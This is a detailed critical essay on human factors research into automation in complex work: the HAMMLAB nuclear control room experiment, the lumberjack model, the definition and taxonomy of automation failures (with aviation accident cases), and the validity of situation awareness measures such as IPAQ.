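The workload result agrees with other research on computerized procedures. Le Blanc and colleagues concluded in 2015 that experiments had not demonstrated many of the proposed benefits, including reduced workload and greater efficiency. Huang and Hwang (2009) found fewer errors with computerized procedures than with paper ones, but no difference in workload or situation awareness. Converse (1995) also reported fewer errors with a version of COPMA, though participants took longer. Converse's error finding is doubtful, because Converse counted looking ahead in the paper procedure as an error,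 and Le Blanc and colleagues consider looking ahead good practice.

The lack of a workload effect may therefore be due more to the procedure software than to the complexity of the work. An operator who no longer looks up a valve's position still has to check that the software looked up the right valve, which may take about as much effort. Automating a different job, such as holding a water level steady for an hour, might reduce operators' workload far more.

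The first degrees-of-freedom value is 3 because there were four settings. The second is 63, which results from treating all 24 operators as separate cases while allowing for their three roles in the crew: (24 − 3) × (4 − 1) = 63. But the three members of a crew faced the same fault and discussed it, so their answers were probably similar. If the analysis ignored this, the questionnaire results look more certain than they are.

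Response time and OPAS scores presumably describe a whole crew, so there are eight results per setting instead of 24. This could partly explain why automation had detectable effects only on operators' questionnaire answers.

Jamieson and Skraaning have also changed how they classify the crews' task performance. The tables in their 2018 slides and their reply to Kaber use the coding of the 2014 meta-analysis, and they show a zero for routine performance in the HAMMLAB experiment and an empty cell for performance after a failure. In the 2019 article, they report finding no effect on failure performance and, according to Wickens and colleagues, state that the study did not measure routine performance. The earlier tables apparently record the same null result as routine performance. The change is understandable, since the plant had a fault but the procedure software was working normally, and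 the coding has no obvious place for that combination.

### The size of the awareness effect

In their 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning give an effect size of 0.30 for situation awareness, next to F(3,63) = 2.68. The two numbers do not belong to the same test. The effect size is partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the variation that goes with the setting, as a share of that variation plus the unexplained variation, or error. It follows directly from F and the two degrees of freedom:

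partial eta squared = (df1 × F) / (df1 × F + df2)

For situation awareness, df1 × F is 3 × 2.68 = 8.04, and 8.04 / (8.04 + 63) is about 0.11. The same calculation reproduces the effect sizes that Jamieson and Skraaning give for the cooperation ratings (0.41) and the out-of-the-loop ratings (0.20), so the formula fits their analysis and only the 0.30 does not match.

According to a footnote in Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to Kaber, the 0.30 comes from a linear contrast, which tests whether scores rise or fall steadily from the lowest setting to the highest. With four settings, the usual method multiplies an operator's four scores by −3, −1, 1 and 3 and adds the results. A positive total means that awareness tended to rise with automation. For example, scores of 50, 55, 60 and 65 give a total of 50.

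The steady trend is only one component of the overall difference between four settings, so its effect size could not have exceeded 0.11 if the authors had measured both against the same error. They must have used a separate error term for the trend, most likely the variation between individual operators' trends. With 21 degrees of freedom, an effect size of 0.30 would then give F = 21 × 0.30/0.70 = 9 and p ≈ 0.007.

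This matters because the overall test is borderline. The slides report p = 0.05, but F(3,63) = 2.68 gives about 0.054, just short of the usual threshold. The trend test is clearer and suits a model that predicts a steady change, but its weights assume that the settings are equally far apart, which the definition of degree of automation cannot establish. A positive total also doesn't mean that awareness rose at every step. Scores of 50, 60, 60 and 60 give a total of 30, although nothing changes after the first step. A designer would learn from such scores only that some software is better than none.

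A comparison of the three effects should use the overall figure for each. For situation awareness that figure is 0.11, which makes the improvement the smallest of the three effects, and the drop in rated cooperation is by far the largest. If 0.30 is used instead, the improvement in situation awareness looks larger than the decline in the out-of-the-loop ratings. The formula also gives 0.58 for the gain in routine performance on FITNESS, but with so few participants the true value could be much lower.

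### The conclusion and the five objections

In the abstract of *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that their results add to the evidence against applying the lumberjack model to complex work. They advise designers to be cautious about extending predictions from simple tasks to complex ones, and call for more tests of the model in complex settings. In the article, they write more bluntly that the "results fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model". This is overstated, because the out-of-the-loop ratings changed in the direction the model predicts. They discounted this change because performance had not declined.

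Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

1. The fault was in the plant's pressure relief system, whereas a proper test requires the procedure software itself to fail.
2. IPAQ measures whether operators know which parameters are important, not whether they know the current values of those parameters.
3. Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which agreed with the model.
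4. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in failure performance.
5. Without a measure of routine performance, the study could not compare routine work with work during a failure.

They still welcomed the attempt to test the model with professionals in a realistic setting. They did not claim to have shown that the model applies in such settings, and they called whether it does an open question that needs more research of the same kind.

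In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points and did not soften their conclusion. They began by correcting what they considered a misrepresentation in the critique, which their abstract does not identify.

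## What counts as an automation failure

The first of the five objections goes deepest. If it is right, researchers would have learned little about failure performance from the HAMMLAB experiment even with a hundred crews. Wickens and colleagues reason as follows:

1. The lumberjack model predicts how people perform when the automation itself fails, meaning the automation whose degree the researchers varied.
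2. In HAMMLAB the researchers varied the automation of the procedures, and the procedure system worked. A valve in the plant failed.
3. The experiment therefore did not test the prediction about failure performance.

They added that a fault-management aid could plausibly improve operators' handling of a fault if the aid itself does not fail. On that view, it is no surprise that crews with more automation did no worse. For a proper test, they wanted the procedure system to become unavailable or make a mistake, such as suggesting a wrong step or not telling operators about a critical state of the relief system.

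The 2014 meta-analysis had already counted only complete breakdowns of the automation as failures, so they did not invent the first premise to explain away an awkward result. The second premise is easier to dispute because it depends on where the procedure system ends and the plant begins.

### The narrow and the broad definition

Skraaning and Jamieson answered in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers had never properly worked out what an automation failure is, and that two definitions in use are both unsatisfactory. Cooke summarizes these definitions in a commentary on the article, *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*. The narrow definition covers only failures of the support system, while the broad one includes any misconception a person has about the automation.

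Angelina Sebok and Wickens have used both definitions. In 2017 they took what Skraaning and Jamieson describe as a broad view, counting any unexpected behaviour of the automation as a failure. In 2020 they co-authored the critique that did not count the stuck valve as an automation failure.

The narrow definition lets defenders of the model dismiss almost any null result from a realistic simulator. Most plant faults start in pumps, valves, sensors and power supplies, so a realistic fault will usually begin outside the aid. But the definition also excludes many of the accidents that people cite in support of the model, because those began outside the automation too.

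The broad definition has the opposite problem, since it makes failure depend on the operator's state of mind. Suppose 20 crews work with little automation and 20 with a lot, and the same sensor fails for all of them. The fault surprises 4 crews in the first group and 8 in the second. A surprised crew needs 60 seconds to recover, and any other crew needs 10. If only surprising events count as failures, the average recovery time after a failure is 60 seconds in both groups, so the extra automation looks harmless. The average over all crews is 20 seconds with little automation and 30 seconds with a lot.

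In that example the broad definition hides a real effect. It can also make a false claim hard to disprove. When a crew with a lot of automation copes well, a defender of the model can say that the crew understood the automation, so nothing failed, and the good performance never counts against the prediction. To avoid both problems, researchers have to define failure by what happened to the equipment and then measure how people responded.

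### Turkish Airlines 1951

Skraaning and Jamieson tested the narrow definition on three aviation events. The clearest is the 25 February 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam, in which nine people died.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one showed −8 feet while the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, used that altimeter's reading. It is supposed to switch to a "flare" mode and reduce power to idle just before touchdown, and the reading of −8 feet caused it to do so.

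The autopilot used the other altimeter, which was working. It kept the aircraft on its path towards the runway. With the engines idling, it could do this only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft. The aircraft was also joining that path from above, so the pilots expected low power for a while. By the time the stall warning went off, they had too little height to recover.

Both automatic systems did only what their designers had built them to do. Under a strict reading of the narrow definition, then, no automation would count as having failed. Ozkazanc, a flight safety officer at Turkish Airlines, took this view in a slide presentation, which lists a history of radio altimeter problems on the aircraft and then "No failures with automation during flight". Someone who counts the altimeter as part of the automation would conclude from the same facts that the automation did fail.

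Van Paassen and colleagues concede that an engineer may not regard sensors as part of the automation. They argue that operators care about the function, and will consider the automation to have failed if any fault removes its support or makes it act wrongly. The operators' view is better for research on human performance, because the pilots had the same problem to solve whether the fault was in the altimeter or in the autothrottle's software.

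The broad definition includes the accident, but for a poor reason. Dekker's (2023) human factors report on the crash called it an automation surprise and said that industry-wide training did not teach crews how the automation actually works or how subtle failures affect it. The captain had close to 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737, and the airline's training at least matched the industry standard. If another crew had known that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter and had pushed the power back up at once, nothing would have failed under the broad definition, even though the altimeter and the autothrottle had behaved in exactly the same way.

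### Qantas 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, suddenly pitched nose-down off Western Australia. The fault was partly inside the automation. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that the aircraft's electronics sent some data with the wrong label, so the software briefly read other values as the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The errors were too brief for the software's checks to catch. A flawed check is an automation fault even under the narrow definition, so this case is weaker evidence against that definition than the Turkish one.

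The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, are closer to the Turkish accident. A system called MCAS was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft came near a stall. It activated when the angle of attack was above a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted, and it continued while all three conditions held. On both flights a faulty sensor gave falsely high angle-of-attack readings from the start, so MCAS activated as soon as the pilots had retracted the flaps and were flying by hand.

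Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person watching the same signal would have concluded that the sensor was broken, because a stalling aircraft doesn't accelerate and climb normally. MCAS had no rule for drawing that conclusion. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if the two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees and it has not already acted in the same event.

The aircraft used the faulty sensor's signal not only to trigger MCAS but also to correct the captain's speed and altitude readings and activate the captain's stall warning, so the pilots had to deal with several alarms and checklists at once. Van Paassen and colleagues note that Boeing had expected pilots to treat an MCAS failure as an ordinary trim problem with a known procedure. A laboratory experiment in which an aid simply switches off would not reproduce the difficulty these pilots faced.

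| Event | What was faulty | What the automation did | Failure on the narrow definition? | Failure on the broad definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | One radio altimeter | Reduced power as if landing | Only if the altimeter is part of the automation | Yes |
| Qantas 72 | Data labels, and the software's check on the data | Pitched the nose down | Yes, at least in part | Yes |
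| 737 MAX crashes | One angle-of-attack sensor | Repeatedly pushed the nose down | Only if the sensor is part of the automation | Yes |
| HAMMLAB experiment | One valve in the relief system | Stopped at the step it could not complete | No | Only if the stop surprised the crew |

### The stuck valve

In their rejoinder to the commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson described the HAMMLAB scenario in more detail than before. It had three phases. The crew first spent about 30 minutes on a routine test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that every relief valve had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew was expected to close the block valve coupled to the stuck relief valve.

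In the second phase, a disturbance such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump activated the relief system. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. In the third phase, the reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again.

During the test, the procedure system signaled the valves to reset, but one stayed open. The plant then did not meet the conditions for the next step, so the automation could not proceed. Skraaning and Jamieson consider this the same kind of event as the aviation cases, in which automation worked as its designers intended but something it depended on had failed.

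The resemblance is only partial, because the autothrottle and MCAS acted on false data and did the wrong thing, whereas the procedure system had correct data and rightly stopped. The accidents are good evidence that automation can work as designed and still endanger people, but they do not establish that a fault counts as an automation failure when the automation responds to it correctly.

Skraaning and Jamieson have a better argument available than the comparison with the accidents. Wickens and colleagues accept sudden unavailability as a failure, and software that cannot get past a step has become partly unavailable. A crew at the highest setting then loses the most help and a crew working on paper loses none, so the loss grows with the degree of automation, as the lumberjack model requires. The classification by van Paassen and colleagues also supports this reading, because it includes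 failing actuators, the devices that carry out automation's commands, among the basic failures of automation. A valve that does not respond to a reset signal is at least similar.

However, the software had never been responsible for what the crews had to do next. In the meta-analysis, people took over the automated task by hand. In HAMMLAB, the automated task was the valve test, but the crews had to work out that the block valve could isolate the fault and then close it under pressure. This measures how well crews manage a plant fault after working with more or less automation, which is sensible to measure but different from how well they take over an automated task.

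### A taxonomy of failures

Skraaning and Jamieson wanted a definition broad enough to cover what happens in industry but specific enough for researchers to agree on what they are studying. They proposed an initial taxonomy with three categories of problem that automation causes for operators, and a separate one for problems that start with people and organizations:

- **Elementary automation failures** are isolated faults in the automation itself. An automatic controller that loses its power supply is an example.
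- **Systemic automation failures** arise between parts that depend on one another, as when a broken sensor gives MCAS a false angle of attack.
- **Human-automation interaction breakdowns** come from a design that does not suit the people using it, such as automation that changes to a mode they cannot easily see.
- **Human and organizational slips or misconceptions** include switching automation off by accident, which is how Skraaning and Jamieson classify the crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401.

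They classify mechanisms, meaning characteristic patterns in which components, software and people work or interact badly. They distinguish a mechanism from the root cause of an event and from its effect on the operator. They wanted to give researchers realistic failures to build into their experiments.

One accident can involve several mechanisms. In the rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson classify Turkish Airlines 1951 as a systemic failure, because the automation was working outside the conditions it was designed for, and also as an interaction breakdown, because of the unexpected mode. Dekker's criticism of the training would place it in the fourth category as well. This overlap does little harm when the categories serve as a collection of ideas for scenarios, but it matters more if a researcher wants to compare how people cope with different categories.

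### The replies

Mica Endsley rejected most of the HAMMLAB study, partly on statistical grounds, but she agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that the valve fault was representative of many automation failures. That is a significant concession from a defender of the lumberjack effect, though it concerns whether such faults are realistic, while the objection was about whether this one tested the model.

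She criticized the taxonomy much more strongly, saying that it mixed causes with effects. For example, accidentally switching automation off is listed as a human slip, but a badly designed interface may have caused the slip. An operator may misunderstand what the automation does because of poor training, which is in one category, or because the automation is needlessly complex, which is in another. She also argued that the fourth category blamed operators for mistakes without tracing those mistakes to design or the organization. She saw no evidence that people respond differently to the 13 kinds of failure on the list.

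Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a taxonomy sorts things and does not have to explain what causes what. They called her claim about blame incorrect because most entries in the fourth category named causes such as poor usability, inadequate training, excessive workload or company policy. They conceded her last point and said that experiments at Halden were now studying how operators respond to systemic failures.

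Her last point matters most to the dispute over the lumberjack model. If people respond in the same way to a controller that stops working and one that acts on wrong information, experimenters can use whichever is easier to simulate. Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues (2021) which suggests that the kind of failure can matter. Teams used a remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. When a display stopped showing location information, team members passed the information to one another. When a supposedly autonomous teammate, played by a member of the research staff, misunderstood them, they could only solve the problem by repeating the request, and many teams gave up and moved on to the next target. The experiment did not compare the categories of the taxonomy, so it does not answer Endsley's criticism, but it gives researchers some reason to expect differences.

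Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies automation in air traffic control and defence, liked the taxonomy but found its categories overlapped. He asked how faulty output from an elementary failure differs from misleading advice from an unreliable aid, which counts as an interaction breakdown. He also asked how hidden problems in the automation's logic, a systemic failure, differ from hidden modes, another interaction breakdown.

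Skraaning and Jamieson answered that an elementary failure is a loss of function, while a breakdown is a weakness in the design of the interaction. Designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, even if unwisely, whereas errors in logic are unintentional. An engineer with the design documents can make these distinctions, but an operator can seldom tell whether a designer intended the software's baffling behavior. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that mechanisms from different categories may affect operators in similar ways. The categories are therefore more useful for finding realistic failures than for predicting how operators will perform.

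Loft also mentioned failures that do not fit the taxonomy. In studies of software that recommends plans for uncrewed vehicles, the advice is sometimes wrong because the commander's intentions have changed or fog has closed in. The sensors and software work as they should, but the software lacks a fact that the operator has. This is probably closest to automation working outside its design conditions, though the conditions are ordinary.

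Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, suggested turning the categories into labels, so that one event could have several. Inadequate training might then count as both an organizational problem and an interaction breakdown, because a better analysis of the work could have reduced the need for training. This would deal with the overlap between categories with few drawbacks. She also worried that investigators who read "automation failure" would look only at the technology, and that those who read "human performance challenges" would focus on the operator, so they would overlook the organization in both cases. Skraaning and Jamieson reworded parts of the taxonomy in response.

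Caldwell, who works on spaceflight operations, rejected both definitions that Skraaning and Jamieson had criticized. He argued that if every wrong idea about automation is a failure, then so is a student pilot's confusion between the rate and the angle of descent, which is just an early stage of learning. He also objected that the narrow definition draws a hard line between the task and the features that support it, such as displays and advice. In most automated work, people and machines share the task through those features, so the line makes sense only for a system that runs with no human input.

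A researcher can learn something about what crews do by switching off a procedure system and leaving the rest of the plant running, without claiming that the procedure system is the whole plant. The narrow definition describes a legitimate kind of experiment, but it does harm when researchers treat that kind as the only one.

Caldwell instead recommended failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and rates each by probability, severity and ease of detection. Skraaning and Jamieson saw a use for it but noted that it normally covers one failure at a time, and only failures that somebody has thought of. On the Turkish flight, the danger came from a combination of a wrong altimeter reading, an autopilot that held the flight path and an approach on which low power seemed normal.

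Van Paassen and colleagues proposed an alternative with four classes, based on Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skilled action, following rules and reasoning from knowledge. In a basic failure, a part such as a sensor or actuator does not work. In a design-induced failure, everything works but the designers did not foresee the situation. Their example is a cockpit door that opened automatically, as designed, when a 737 MAX lost cabin pressure in January 2024, and that then blocked a lavatory door. In a coordination failure, people cannot see or follow what the automation is doing. In a systemic failure, several automatic functions interfere with one another or fail together.

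They call Turkish Airlines 1951 systemic because two automatic systems worked against each other. Skraaning and Jamieson also call it systemic, but because of how the automation depended on its surroundings, so the agreement is partly just a matter of wording. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson found the four classes intuitive but doubted that the last two correspond to Rasmussen's levels.

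Mumaw went further in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), arguing that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how an interface shows what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson thought this was too limited and wanted to understand recurring failures before choosing a remedy. But Mumaw's approach suits the Turkish accident, in which the pilots mainly needed to know that the autothrottle had changed to its landing mode.

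### The revised taxonomy

Skraaning and Jamieson's rejoinder included a revised taxonomy, and several of the changes they discussed came from accidents described in the commentaries. Mumaw had described the crash of Kenya Airways flight 507, on which the autopilot was never engaged, so they suggested adding failure to activate automation to the entries on accidentally switching it on or off. They also drew on Aeroflot-Nord flight 821 to describe automation that compensates for an abnormal condition and so conceals it until somebody disconnects the automation. They had previously described this only for failed components. Emilie Roth's account of the Fukushima Daiichi accidents and other commentaries persuaded them that they should have included designers' lack of foresight from the start.

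Skraaning and Jamieson kept human and organizational slips separate from the problems that automation causes, against the advice of Cooke and several others. Cooke argued that a driver's wrong idea of what a car's "autopilot" can do may come from the product's name and design, so the mistake isn't independent of the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that if every bad outcome with automation counts as an automation failure, the term no longer distinguishes anything, and nobody can build an experiment on it. They also acknowledged that the entries they added get harder to understand as they become more detailed, and that those mentioning particular conditions, such as weather, may not carry over from one industry to another.

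### Which failures researchers have studied

Skraaning and Jamieson suggested that experimenters rely almost exclusively on a sudden, unexplained loss of automation. Loft thought this was true of much research, including his own, in which air traffic control software misses some conflicts between aircraft for no reason participants can discover. He added that participants typically receive a fixed number of failures at random times, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on the circumstances, and experienced people could predict when they would need to step in.

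Kanaan and Donmez checked the claim for automated driving. They reviewed 164 studies and could place 93 failure events in the taxonomy. As quoted in the rejoinder, they counted 82 studies (88%) with interaction breakdowns, specifically unexpected or hidden modes; 22 (20%) with takeovers that could come from elementary failures; and two with systemic failures.

If the total is 93, the first percentage is right but the second is wrong, because 22 out of 93 is about 24%. The three counts also add up to 106, so some studies must belong to more than one category unless one of the counts is wrong. Systemic failures are rare either way, at two out of 93, or about 2%.

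These numbers contradict Skraaning and Jamieson's suggestion in one respect, because the most common failure in driving studies is, by their own taxonomy, a hidden or unexpected mode. Given the overlap Loft described, though, another reader might have coded some of those events as elementary. Kanaan and Donmez still concluded that the studies cover few types of failure and that many use similar takeover scenarios. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma had made a harsher version of this criticism in 2021, arguing that most takeover research bears little resemblance to real automated driving.

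The review covers driving research in general, so it does not show which failures appeared in the 18 studies of the 2014 meta-analysis. But Skraaning and Jamieson fairly reported that none of the fifteen commentaries defended the failures researchers usually simulate as representative of real ones.

### What the stuck valve tested

An operator dealing with a failure has to notice it, understand it and act. The HAMMLAB scenario could not show whether complacency makes crews slower to notice a failure, because at the higher automation settings the software did the checking and stopped when a valve stayed open. An operator would have been right to trust it completely. Wickens and colleagues' objection therefore holds on this point, however failure is defined.

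Their objection is much weaker for understanding and acting. Operators who are out of the loop should be slower to take over whether the fault is in the software or in a valve. The problem was hard enough to show such a difference, because some crews found the block valve, some tried less productive approaches and some never solved the scenario. The stuck valve was a reasonable test of whether automation had left crews with a poor understanding of the relief system.

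The two influences can cancel out. Suppose the software helps a crew notice the open valve 20 seconds sooner, but the crew takes 20 seconds longer to think of the block valve because it only watched the test. The total response time is then the same as with paper procedures, even though automation has had the harmful effect the model predicts. Timing how long the crew takes to notice the fault and to deal with it separately would reveal this effect.

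A small change to the scenario would have met the objection. If the valve's position sensor had also failed, the software would have displayed "closed" and gone on to the next step, acting on false data as the autothrottle did. Skraaning and Jamieson would call that a systemic failure. It also fits Wickens and colleagues' description of a proper test, because the procedure system would have left the crew uninformed about a critical state of the relief system. The same sensor could mislead a crew using paper procedures. The experimenters would therefore have to leave another sign of the open valve, such as a high temperature in the outlet pipe, for operators who were still checking the plant themselves.

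## What the awareness questionnaire and the operators' ratings measured

As automation increased, the HAMMLAB operators scored higher on the awareness questionnaire, IPAQ, but rated themselves more out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning rely on the first result and play down the second, while their critics do the opposite. The strength of either result as evidence depends on what the researchers asked and how they scored the answers.

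### How IPAQ works

IPAQ came out of attempts at Halden to measure awareness without interrupting the crew. The traditional method was to freeze the simulator and ask questions, and researchers had a version for nuclear control rooms called SACRI. Halden's scientists worried that the pauses disturbed the work, so they tried eye tracking. Process experts marked the parts of the displays that mattered in a given scenario, and an instrument called VISA (Visual Indicator of Situation Awareness) measured how much attention operators paid to them. But somebody had to score the eye movements by hand, which took too much work to be practical. IPAQ keeps the experts' judgement of what matters in a scenario and replaces eye tracking with a short questionnaire:

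1. Experts decide in advance how important certain process parameters are in the scenario. The HAMMLAB questionnaire had eight of them.
2. The crew works through the whole scenario without interruption.
3. Each operator then rates how important each parameter was to the way the scenario developed, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important).
4. The researchers compare each rating with the experts' assessment and record only whether the two agree.
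5. They average the results.

Each agreement with the experts adds 12.5 percentage points, so an operator who agrees with them on six of the eight parameters would score 75%. This scale is coarse for a single operator, but averaging over 24 operators makes it finer. An operator who guessed "important" or "unimportant" at random would score 50% on average.

Loft criticized the questionnaire for offering only two answers. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that operators had used the six-point scale. They said the researchers had reduced the answers to two categories afterwards because subtracting the operators' ratings from the experts' gave misleading results. For example, if the experts rate a parameter 6 and an operator rates it 4, they differ by two points, though both consider it important. If the experts rate it 3 and the operator rates it 4, they differ by only one point but may disagree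 about whether the parameter is important.

Reducing the answers to two categories is therefore defensible, but it discards the difference between an operator who thinks a parameter is slightly important and one who thinks it is crucial. The researchers also seem to have chosen this method while working with the data. The result would be more convincing if other reasonable ways of scoring the same answers also produced it.

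### Knowing what matters and knowing the current state

Wickens and colleagues wanted a measure such as SAGAT, which tests what operators know about the current state of the process, because an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

In the HAMMLAB scenario, a researcher using SAGAT might have stopped the simulator just after the disturbance began, blanked the displays and asked operators whether a certain relief valve was open or closed. With IPAQ, operators reported at the end how important such parameters had been. Three hypothetical operators illustrate how the answers can differ when the valve is open and its position is important.

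| Operator | Thinks the valve's position is important | Believes the valve is | Answer on IPAQ | Answer on SAGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Open | Correct | Correct |
| B | Yes | Closed | Correct | Wrong |
| C | No | Open | Wrong | Correct |

Operator A is the most likely to close the block valve in time. Operator B has stopped keeping track of the plant, in the way the lumberjack model describes, but still gets a full score on IPAQ. Operator C has seen the indicator without understanding what it means for the plant, which IPAQ detects but the question about the valve's position does not. That understanding is part of situation awareness, so IPAQ measures something relevant. Researchers using SAGAT can also measure it by asking what a reading implies.

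SAGAT might not have changed the result in this scenario. The more automated software stopped at the open valve, so crews using it could have been more likely to answer "open" when asked about it. To find out whether these crews had lost track of the plant, the researchers would also have needed to ask about things the software was not checking for them, such as the trend in reactor pressure. Other researchers at Halden have pointed out that freeze questions used in control rooms concentrate on such trends. They developed a questionnaire that also asks about the status of safety functions and main systems such as the coolant supply.

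### General knowledge and hints from the software

Wickens and colleagues also argued that IPAQ partly measures general knowledge of the plant. A licensed operator knows that reactor pressure is important when a relief valve sticks open, and could rate it correctly without watching the scenario.

Operators may be able to answer some items from general knowledge, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean high awareness. That doesn't explain why scores rose with automation, though, because every operator worked in all four settings and had the same general knowledge in each. If an operator can answer five of the eight items from training alone, those answers will be correct with paper procedures and with the most automated software, and only the other three can change. General knowledge therefore makes the questionnaire less sensitive to differences between settings, whichever direction they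 go.

A change in what operators learned during the scenario is a more likely source of error. A crew using software that displays plant data inside the procedure repeatedly sees which parameters the procedure depends on, while a crew using paper has to look for them among everything else on the displays. The software could therefore teach operators which parameters are important without helping them follow the values. IPAQ scores would then rise even if knowledge of the plant's current state stayed the same or declined.

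Pointing operators to the right parameters is a real benefit, as a sceptic of the lumberjack model could argue, and it might help a crew find the cause of a fault. But the model's prediction is about operators who no longer follow the process, and a hint about what to watch isn't evidence that they watched it.

### Asking after the scenario

Endsley's main criticism was that crews answered after the scenario, when they may already have worked out what went wrong. One crew might recognize the stuck valve within a minute and another after twenty, yet both could give the same ratings. When a crew has to stop a loss of coolant, that delay matters more than its final answer.

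Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the valve failure came up in all three phases of the scenario, so operators did not have to recall it as an isolated event. They also quoted Endsley's own view that experts keep updating their understanding as they work, and asked why a retrospective questionnaire should suit IPAQ less than other measures that rely on the same kind of memory.

Their answer deals with forgetting, but Endsley objected that operators learn too much by the end. A fault that keeps causing trouble is easy to remember, but a slow crew also has three chances to understand it before the questionnaire. Each crew ran four variants of the scenario, each with a different relief valve failing. By the second or third, operators had a good reason to rate the relief system as important, whatever they had noticed that day.

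If every crew had caught up by the end, the scores should have been similar in all four settings. Late understanding could explain the rise only if automation helped crews catch up, perhaps by stopping at the failed valve. The IPAQ scores would then show that crews with more automation understood the problem better by the end, but not what they knew when the valve first stuck.

Freezing the simulator is the obvious remedy, but it would interrupt the conversation of three people diagnosing a fault together, as well as the plant. A question about a valve may also draw their attention to it, which would spoil a scenario that depends on whether they notice it. Loft, who shared the doubts about IPAQ, accepted that pausing a realistic simulation is often difficult and unwelcome, and said he understood the choice not to do so. He mentioned an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method,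 in which operators answer questions with their displays still visible. This fits the view that awareness is partly a matter of knowing where to find information, but the questions can still give hints.

### The evidence that IPAQ is valid

Endsley called IPAQ an unvalidated measure that no published study had used, and noted that the only references for it were two unpublished internal documents. Jamieson and Skraaning posted a supplement with their scales and instruments alongside *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* in July 2019, so the questionnaire is less obscure than this criticism suggests, but publishing it doesn't show that it measures awareness.

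In their 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning answered the complaint that IPAQ was unfamiliar by pointing to another HAMMLAB experiment, on teamwork and task management, in which IPAQ scores changed with the scenario. The scores therefore depend partly on the situation, not only on what operators knew beforehand. However, the experts' answers are specific to each scenario, and some sets are easier to match than others. Scores could differ between two scenarios because the important parameters were more obvious in one of them, even if operators followed both equally well.

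The other piece of evidence concerns VISA, the eye-tracking method that inspired IPAQ. In two Halden studies, VISA scores correlated with SACRI scores at −0.52 and −0.53, so each set of scores accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in the other. Two measures of the same thing should normally rise together, so these negative correlations support VISA only if a low score on one of the instruments meant good awareness. Skraaning and Jamieson do not explain whether it did. Even if it did, the studies had tested VISA's measurement of where operators looked, which IPAQ replaced. A direct comparison of IPAQ with SACRI in the same scenarios would be much stronger evidence.

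Skraaning and Jamieson replied more broadly that nobody has sufficiently validated any measure of situation awareness for process control, despite long efforts. They also considered the criticism from Wickens and colleagues disingenuous, because the 2014 meta-analysis had included indirect measures of awareness too. Their complaint about unequal standards is fair. But if every available measure is doubtful, a rise on one of them is only weak evidence against the model, and the declines in the meta-analysis are equally weak support for it.

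Endsley also doubted that the scores differed, because the 95% confidence intervals for the four settings overlapped a great deal. Skraaning and Jamieson are right to reject this argument. If three operators scored 40, 60 and 80 with paper procedures and 44, 65 and 86 with automation, the averages would be 60 and 65, and the intervals around them would overlap almost completely because the operators differ so much from one another. Yet all three would have improved, by 4, 5 and 6 points. When the same people work in every setting, what matters is how consistently their scores change, and ordinary intervals around each average don't show that.

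The data from 2002 might show whether IPAQ measures the kind of awareness that helps crews handle a failure. Endsley cites two studies in which better situation awareness was associated with faster takeovers after a problem with the automation. If IPAQ measures that kind of awareness, crews with higher scores should have closed the block valve sooner than other crews in the same setting. Eight crews are too few for a precise estimate, but a clear relationship would make the questionnaire more credible. Without any sign of one, it would be harder to treat the rise in scores as an advantage of automation.

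### What the operators rated

The operators also rated how well they and the automation had cooperated, and answered questions about out-of-the-loop performance. Wickens and colleagues say these questions covered difficulties that Endsley and Esin Kiris had described in 1995, and so directly addressed the main assumptions of the lumberjack model. According to a note in the 2018 slides, higher scores on the out-of-the-loop scale meant less difficulty carrying out the procedure.

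An operator may struggle to carry out a procedure because they have lost track of the plant, or because the software is awkward, the screen is crowded, or a sequence has stopped and they don't know how to continue. Only losing track of the plant is a loss of situation awareness in the usual sense. Not knowing how to continue a stopped sequence is close to what "trouble taking over" means in the model. The stuck valve did stop the software this way, so the ratings may partly reflect the predicted effect.

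The cooperation ratings are harder to interpret because the analysis compared all four settings, including the manual one, which had no procedure software to cooperate with. In that setting, operators may have rated the plant's other automation, or given a good rating because nothing had hindered them. The large drop in this rating as automation increased could therefore partly reflect whether operators had new software to criticize. Comparing only the three software settings would avoid this problem.

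Wickens and colleagues accused Jamieson and Skraaning of giving less weight to data that didn't fit their argument. Wickens and colleagues accepted that ratings can be invalid, but thought these ratings deserved more attention because the questions were so close to the research topic. They also asked why anyone had collected such ratings if they had little to offer designers.

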